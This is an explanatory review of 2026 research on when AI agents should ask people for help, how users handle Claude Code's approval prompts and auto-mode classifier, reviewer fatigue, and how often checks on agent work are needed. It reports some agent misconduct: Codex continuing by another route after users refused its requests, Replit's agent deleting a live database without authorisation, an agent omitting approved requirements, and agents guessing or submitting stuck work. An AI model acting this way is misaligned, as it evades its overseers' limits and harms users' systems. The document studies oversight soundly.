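A successful search saves the cost of the person's time to answer, η, and the expected wait for a reply, which is 1/a periods at a cost of w each, where a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. Each search costs c. If η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should give up searching after five failures. How soon it should ask depends on the cost of notifying the person. It should ask at once if that cost is 1.5 or less, but search three times first if it is 8.

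#### Other work can be a reason to ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work has a reason to ask instead of searching, because a search takes time away from that work, whereas the person can answer while it continues. The table gives the average total cost when each period of delay, each notification and each answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The fact has a 50% chance of being on record, and one search is enough to find out whether it is.

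| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search first if it has no other work. If it has one period of work left, it should ask first, although the saving is small. If the person is unavailable, it should search while it waits and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. The chance that the person has to answer is 75% under this plan, compared with 50% if the agent searches first.

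The better plan therefore uses more of the person's attention. In a wider set of cases, Wang and colleagues found that an extra period of work raised the best expected number of human answers at least 88% of the time. The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

#### Why each agent can't have its own priority score

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately and having the person answer the question with the highest score is always the optimal way to share the person's attention. Their proof uses three tasks and a person who is always available.

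- Task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its missing fact is on record.
- Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance.
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can supply its missing fact.

With only A and B, answering A first costs less (6.10 against 6.135). With C added, answering B first costs less (7.36 against 7.65). The better order changes even though tasks A and B do not, so no fixed score for each task can rank them correctly in both cases.

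A's agent will probably find its fact without help, so when C is also waiting, it is better for the person to answer B while A's agent searches. If the search succeeds, the person can go straight to C.

Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues developed an approximation. They solve the problem exactly for every single task and every pair, and define the price of sharing the person between tasks i and j as

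Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Vᵢⱼ is the lowest cost when the two tasks share a person, and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the lowest costs when each has its own. Suppose neither agent has other work, only the person can help either of them, and the person is available half the time. One task then has to wait an extra two periods. If each period of delay costs 1, sharing the person adds 2 to the cost. The method chooses the next step using the sum of the single-task costs and the costs added by sharing for all the pairs.

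#### How well the method worked

In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was at most 1.87% above it. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

The pairwise method's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a stronger baseline, a policy that weighs each agent's choices just as carefully but ignores their effect on other agents. Most of the method's advantage over the simple rules therefore came from better decisions about each task, not from coordination. Coordination became more useful as the number of tasks grew, reducing cost by 12.1% with 48 tasks.

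Wang and colleagues then ran the agents on a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and used a script to play the person. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a limit the person had not stated. A search returned six documents, which included old versions, drafts and suppliers' suggestions, but only sometimes the real limit.

The pairwise method had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one. Its largest saving over the policy that ignored other agents was 11.2%, when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. Results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks behind that figure (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points), but the mathematical model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. The experiment tests the coordination method, not the language model's judgement, because a separate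 policy determined when each agent should ask.

### Wrong answers and wrong probabilities

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. Real records go out of date, and people misread questions or answer before they have worked out what they want. In the supplier experiment, the agents recognised all 91 search results that contained the real limit and rejected all 276 that did not. Wang and colleagues point out that they designed the documents to make this possible, so the result doesn't show that the assumption holds in general.

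The agents in the model also never act on a guess and fix the mistake later, so the model helps in deciding whether to ask or search, but not whether to ask or guess.

It also assumes that the central program knows the probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested their method with wrong estimates, such as half the true chance that a fact was on record. The average gap from the best cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but in one case the gap was 10.3%. When the person was available more often than the method assumed, the policy that ignored other agents did slightly better.

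An agent's confidence in its own guesses may be less reliable than these estimates. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies an agent that can pass a task to a stronger model, and shows that a threshold rule works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that guesses it is 70% sure of are right about 70% of the time. Suppose the agent in the first example is 95% sure of guesses that are right only 70% of the time. It will refuse to ask any question that would lose it more than 1.5 points, although the answer is worth 9. Each time it skips a question that would lose it 5 points, it ends up 4 points worse off on average than if it had asked.

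### Which facts an agent needs early

An answer may be worth less the longer an agent has worked without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 tasks from three benchmarks, each with some information removed. The agents could not ask questions. The researchers supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model typically needed with full instructions. A message might read, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

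Each model attempted each version of a task three times. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that require tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains bugs in real software. A goal is what the agent should produce, an input is the data it should use, and a constraint is a rule it should follow.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
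|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task almost completely made up for the incomplete instructions, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point comes after the first or second step. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the agents chose another format by default. By 90% of the expected steps, all of them had finished a file in the wrong format.

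Asking about missing inputs was less urgent. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database and may find it without asking. For missing constraints, the MCP-Atlas results couldn't be used to judge when to ask, because agents succeeded only 12% of the time even with complete instructions.

On the software tasks, however, learning the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even after 90% of the expected steps. The abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too broad. On MCP-Atlas, late information about inputs did coincide with lower success, but each figure in the table comes from only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference.

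The safest conclusion is that agents should check the goal with the user before they commit to an approach, especially on short tasks. If an input is missing, they can spend longer looking for it themselves before asking.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions drawn from seven office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task had something missing, so asking in 52% of sessions is not obviously excessive. Its questions did come late, however, for tasks where the missing information was the goal. Much newer models have since replaced all three.

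### Do agents know when they need help?

An agent can't always ask at the start, because some gaps appear only after it begins work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks built around such gaps, called blockers. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Each task has three to five blockers, and an agent must resolve all of them to complete the task correctly.

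The agent can ask questions of a language model that plays a knowledgeable colleague. If a question concerns a blocker, the colleague gives the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions by Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of blockers the agent asks about and the share of its questions that concern a blocker. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers scores only 14.5%.

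| Task type | Success with full information | Success when the agent must ask | Blockers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 86–91% | 5–39% | 14–61% |
| Software | 67–85% | 1–9% | 24–36% |

These ranges cover four models from early 2026, each with three attempts per task. The fall in success looks large partly because missing one blocker is enough to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which typically had four each. If finding one blocker didn't affect its chance of finding the others, it would find all four on 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual success rate over three attempts was 39%, so it may have made good use of the answers it received.

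The same model found only 11% of the database blockers when it could read the task but not explore the database. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these blockers.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the database blockers, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

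Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of blockers it had found. Counting only the per-question points, asking raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being about a blocker. Both the model's questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of typical gaps.

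Newer models do much better. On the December 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and Grok 4.7 scores 76%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38%, about half as much. The same model scored about 24% in April, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The benchmark makes asking easier than it often is in practice, because its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

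Other recent tests suggest that agents still often guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes tasks that leave unclear which item the user means. The researchers reviewed 23 successful runs by a model called Terra and found that in 20 it had chosen an item while at least two choices were still plausible. A test that checked only the final result would have counted these guesses as good judgement. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones phrased their questions well but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask one.

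Making agents ask more questions is not enough. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users phrase 74 computer tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% to 44%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In most of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user asked for but got something wrong, which a question might not have prevented.

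An agent may also need to stop because it can't finish, even if the instructions are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a fault that blocked their progress. They had enough evidence of the fault after an average of 7.5 steps, but then made another 38.9 tool calls. About a third continued to the 80-step limit. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person substantially reduced this wasted work, although some models largely ignored the tool. Encouraging agents to use it risked making them hand over problems they could have solved themselves.

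## Approval prompts in a coding agent

An agent's question is worth the interruption only if the person thinks before answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has produced a lot of evidence on whether people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, which required users to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

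In August 2026 Anthropic ended this default for most individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, in which an automatic classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets the rest go ahead. After repeated blocks, the agent goes back to asking the user.

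### What users did with the prompts

Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, but most of an agent's commands are harmless, so an attentive user might approve just as many. Users' settings are better evidence of how careful they were. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who had rules almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

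For many users, then, the real alternative to the classifier was no review at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and traces 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

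### The planted command

To measure how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

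| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. These testers would have added little because they approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

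They also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely above the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

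With detection this low, users spend hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they stop. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. At a detection rate of 13.6%, users answer about 7,350 prompts for every dangerous command they stop, which takes ten hours. At 5%, it takes 28 hours.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The testers worked in a project set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose if a command destroyed a file. Developers would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work, though nobody knows how much harder. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the announcement doesn't say how often this one blocks harmless commands.

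In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the human result believable and agrees that asking people to confirm actions constantly doesn't make them behave safely. However, he points to the 11% of commands that the classifier let through. He also wants Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads to be independently verified.

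Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the paid testers, these developers had something to lose. But they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

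The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on, themselves.

### What people step in for

A planted command tests whether people notice danger, but developers more often step in because the agent has misunderstood them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% said that the agent had misread the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% that it had changed more than they requested, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A prompt that shows a single command gives little sign that the agent has misread the task, so removing such prompts may reduce this kind of oversight less than it seems to.

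Careful developers didn't necessarily read the prompts either. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Warning people about the risks may therefore not be enough to make them read the prompts.

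Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and heard a more flattering account of users' habits. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said approving prompts every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

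Approvals given this way are poor evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that an agent could mistake tiredness for a preference if it learned from these approvals which actions to stop asking about.

### Reviewing plans and reviewing actions

Users treat plans differently. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single actions.

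Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove old accounts from a customer database. An approval prompt might read "Run cleanup.py?", which doesn't show what the agent takes "old" to mean. If the agent instead presents a plan to delete every account inactive for a year, the developer can explain, before the agent deletes any accounts, that some customers buy only every other Christmas.

The 39% doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were faulty. People may reject a plan to ask for a small change, and those who ask for a plan probably intend to read it. But the gap is large, and it fits what developers say they use plans for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that the 17 experienced developers interviewed drafted plans with their agents to settle what they meant before any code existed. It describes this work as establishing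 common ground.

Plan review can become a formality too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. The paper also cites an earlier planning tool whose users approved 82% of its plans, so the rejection rate in Claude Code may not be typical.

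An agent also might not follow an approved plan. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and read it instead of the code. But one practitioner in the *Waypoint* interviews had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes plans easier to question. It separates assumptions the agent has checked in the code from those it only asserts, and lets the developer reject or comment on any assumption. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, but the review took longer.

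### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on approval and more on interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, a turn being the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

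Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking each action and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions could come from how the product works. A user who has to approve each action can halt the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The study counts interruptions but doesn't show whether they came at the right moment.

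There is some reason for doubt, because Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that developers rarely watched their agents work and that most never read the agent's reasoning unprompted. However, those developers gave their agents small tasks in mid-2025, so there was less to watch.

The agent also starts some of these exchanges. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time. Still, these exchanges are far more often about what the user wants than about whether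 a command is safe.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Anthropic argues from the autonomy study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks the important thing is whether people can step in when it matters. This argument is relevant to laws on human oversight.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people will stay able to do so. They agree that current prompts wear people out, but they worry about what happens to people's skills as they have less and less to do. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less they know about the current situation, so they are badly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

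This is a problem for Anthropic's own advice. A developer who has let an agent write and run almost everything for a year may then have to judge a risky change to a production database. Reviewing only high-stakes changes saves attention but gives people less practice at reviewing.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next review even shallower. The mechanism resembles what OpenAI believes happened with thumbs-up ratings, but the paper gives no example of the full loop happening with a coding agent.

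Their remedies cover both software and working conditions. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or review related actions as a batch. Organisations could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding staff for volume alone. However, monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and people may dislike tools that force them to think harder.

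One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that explanations help, but point out that people seldom read them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

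The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. The fall in detection from 17% to 5% supports its claim about fatigue, but tiredness within a session can pass overnight. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months. Anthropic's planted command resembles the test that Mitchell and colleagues propose for reviewers, and an employer could repeat it with staff working on their own code.

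### Fewer requests or better ones

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people judge better when they get fewer prompts, as they should if fatigue were the whole problem. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

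People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. For a second group, a model had already let eight of the actions through, so they saw only ten prompts. They blocked 53.9%. Removing nearly half the prompts brought no improvement. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in long coding sessions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action individually. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to ring the airport about their flight. But Yan found that the third group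 felt no less in control than the others, even though it blocked the least.

Better information in approval prompts has had more promising results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the raw rows.

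Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
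| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but after adjustment the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to stay alert. In real use, where nearly all requests are safe, people would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe ones.

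These results favour both fewer and better requests, because each makes the other practical. The most informative prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short one. That adds nearly half an hour over 100 prompts, which few users would put up with, but less than a minute and a half over five. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most products do the reverse, and that their usual approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much more information.

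In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. A plan review at the start could resolve much of that ambiguity. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. If the share were similar in a coding session of 500 actions, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask four times.

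A better prompt would also let people explain what a refusal covers. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had meant to set. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, which leaves the agent free to find the password elsewhere, or may object to anything that needs the password. They can't explain which they mean if the only buttons are allow and deny.

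## A proposal for where and how often people must check

If people stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, they could instead check an agent's work less often and more thoroughly. They would need to know what information a check requires and how much work an agent can do between checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes answers to both questions. It defines an anchor as any point at which outside information or human judgement enters an AI system's work, such as a checkpoint or a specification that someone writes before the work begins.

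### What a system's own record can't settle

An agent writing a literature review may cite a paper that does not exist but has plausible authors, title, journal and year. A monitor that reads only the review cannot detect this, because the text would be the same if the paper were real. Adding more monitors that read the same text would not help, so someone or something has to search the literature. The problem is common enough to matter, since an audit that Li and colleagues cite found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published early in 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

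A system's internal record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, intermediate steps, outputs and logs. The principal is the person or institution entitled to set the system's goal, and drift is any departure from that goal. The general result is that if two possible runs leave the same record but only one of them has drifted, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly.

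In the Rome booking, for example, the travel assistant's log would look the same whether the user wanted a short stay or a short flight, and only the user could say which.

The proof is sound but close to a truism, because any fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input. It is harder to show that two such runs are possible in a particular deployment, and Li and colleagues accept that this has to be done case by case. The result also rules out only perfect certification. A monitor that reads only the text could still catch many fabricated citations, for example by noticing a volume number that doesn't fit the year.

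The missing information does not have to come from a person. A program could check whether the cited papers exist by looking up every reference in a library catalogue. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that reaches a company's service through an alias, a name that the network could connect to the wrong service without the agent's log showing it. If the service's verified identity is added to the log, software can check that the agent reached the right service. The result therefore shows that some checks need outside information, but only some of that information is human judgement.

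A second theorem is that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, someone could build a system that simulates it and changes goals if the program ever stops. Predicting whether the system keeps its goal would then mean predicting whether the program stops, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do. Li and colleagues conclude that certification before release can't be complete, so checks have to continue during use. But the theorem covers a very broad class of systems over an unlimited future. A developer may still be able to prove that one particular system will keep its goal, or simulate a fixed number of steps. The theorem also gives no reason to think a person would predict any better than a program.

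### How far apart checks can be

Li and colleagues divide a task into units, such as one cycle of a coding agent editing a file, running the tests and trying again. They define p as the lowest probability that a unit ends correctly, given that every unit before it did. The probability that L units in a row are all correct is then at least pᴸ.

The work between two checks is a segment. The developer chooses a target τ, the lowest acceptable probability that a segment contains no error when it reaches the checker. This limits the length of the segment:

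pᴸ ≥ τ

L × ln p ≥ ln τ

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality changes direction in the last line because p is below 1, which makes ln p negative. The longest segment that meets the target is therefore

L\* = ⌊ ln τ / ln p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

| Reliability of each unit (p) | L\* with a 50% target | L\* with a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
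| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

With a 50% target, up to half of all segments may contain an error when the checker sees them. Raising the target to 90% cuts the longest segment for a 99% reliable agent from 68 units to 10. The formula does not show how to choose the target, and it leaves out the resources a check requires and the checker's skill. Li and colleagues describe it as a design convention that does not depend on their theorems.

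### Eight checks or one

Their worked example is a task of 100 units, each 95% reliable, with a check after every 13 units and another at the end, which makes eight checks. They assume that a check finds and corrects a faulty segment with probability q = 0.99. If the work was correct at the last check, the probability that it is correct after the next one is at least

0.95¹³ + (1 − 0.95¹³) × 0.99 ≈ 0.99513

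The probability that all eight checks leave the work correct is at least 0.99513⁸, or about 96.17%, so the probability that at least one leaves an error is at most about 3.83%.

If the only check comes at the end, the probability that the work contains an error by then is up to 99.4%. The check misses 1% of these cases, so the probability of failure is at most 0.994%.

The 0.994% bound for a single check is about a quarter of the 3.83% bound for repeated checks, but the two describe different events. The 3.83% includes every case in which a check leaves an error behind, even if a later check corrects it, while the 0.994% covers only errors in the finished work. Li and colleagues warn that these bounds cannot show which schedule is better.

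A fairer comparison is between the finished work under each schedule. Suppose each later check also has a 99% chance of correcting an error that an earlier one missed. The last of the eight segments has only nine units, so the work contains an error about 37% of the time when it reaches the final check. The finished work is then wrong about 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.99% for a single check. This is a small improvement for seven extra reviews.

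The better argument for earlier checks is that some harm can't be undone. If an agent pays for a non-refundable ticket at unit 30, a check at unit 100 can find the mistake but can't recover the money. Li and colleagues mention that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database without authorisation during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. Even a check every 13 units could come too late for such an action, so Li and colleagues recommend a separate check before any serious irreversible step.

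Finding errors late also wastes work. An agent that is 95% reliable on each unit completes about 19 units on average before its first error in a 100-unit task. With only a final check, the other 81 units contain the error or come after it. With a check every 13 units, that number falls to about 28. If all of those units have to be redone, the seven extra checks save about 53 units of work, so they are worthwhile if each takes less work than about seven and a half units.

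### Does a check catch 99% of errors?

The example assumes that a check corrects 100 units of work as reliably as 13, but a reviewer of the longer stretch has more to read and probably more errors to find. If the final check corrects the work only 96% of the time, its failure bound rises to 3.98%, slightly more than the bound for eight checks. However, finished work can also be easier to check. For example, a reviewer can test a program as a whole once it is finished, but it may not run before then.

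Li and colleagues call the 99% figure illustrative and say that each deployment needs its own measurement. Reviewers may fall well short of it, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did, although those testers were answering quick prompts rather than reviewing carefully. If the eight checks each caught 90% of faulty segments instead of 99%, the bound on the chance of at least one failure would rise from 3.83% to 33%.

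The calculation also assumes that a check never damages correct work, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes replace an AI system's correct answers with wrong ones. It treats a second check as an independent chance to catch an error, but a reviewer who has misunderstood the goal may approve the same mistake eight times.

### Estimating reliability from task lengths

Li and colleagues suggest estimating p partly from time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for many models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. Li and colleagues use the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model whose 50% horizon was about 55 minutes.

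Horizons are now far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These gains are mostly on tasks that software can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged in its November 2026 update that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

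Turning a horizon into a value for p is easy if an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this model, in which the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The longest segment is then the 50% horizon for a 50% target, and about 15% of that for a 90% target, or six hours for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

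Figures from real work suggest much shorter segments. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks its staff delegated to agents in October. Without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though part of the rise may come from staff choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

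These figures don't fit a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 0.46², or 21%, of six-hour tasks, but they completed 35% of the longer group. If one unit is 15 minutes of human work, p is about 93.7% based on the shorter tasks and about 95.7% based on the longer ones. The longest segment is then between 2.5 and 3.75 hours for a 50% target, and between 15 and 30 minutes for a 90% target.

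One explanation, which Ord came to believe, is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that we can't infer this from success rates on tasks of different lengths, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of OpenAI's tasks were easy, with an 83% chance of getting through each three hours of work, and half were hard, with a 9% chance. Agents would complete 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks, even though the failure rate never changed within any task.

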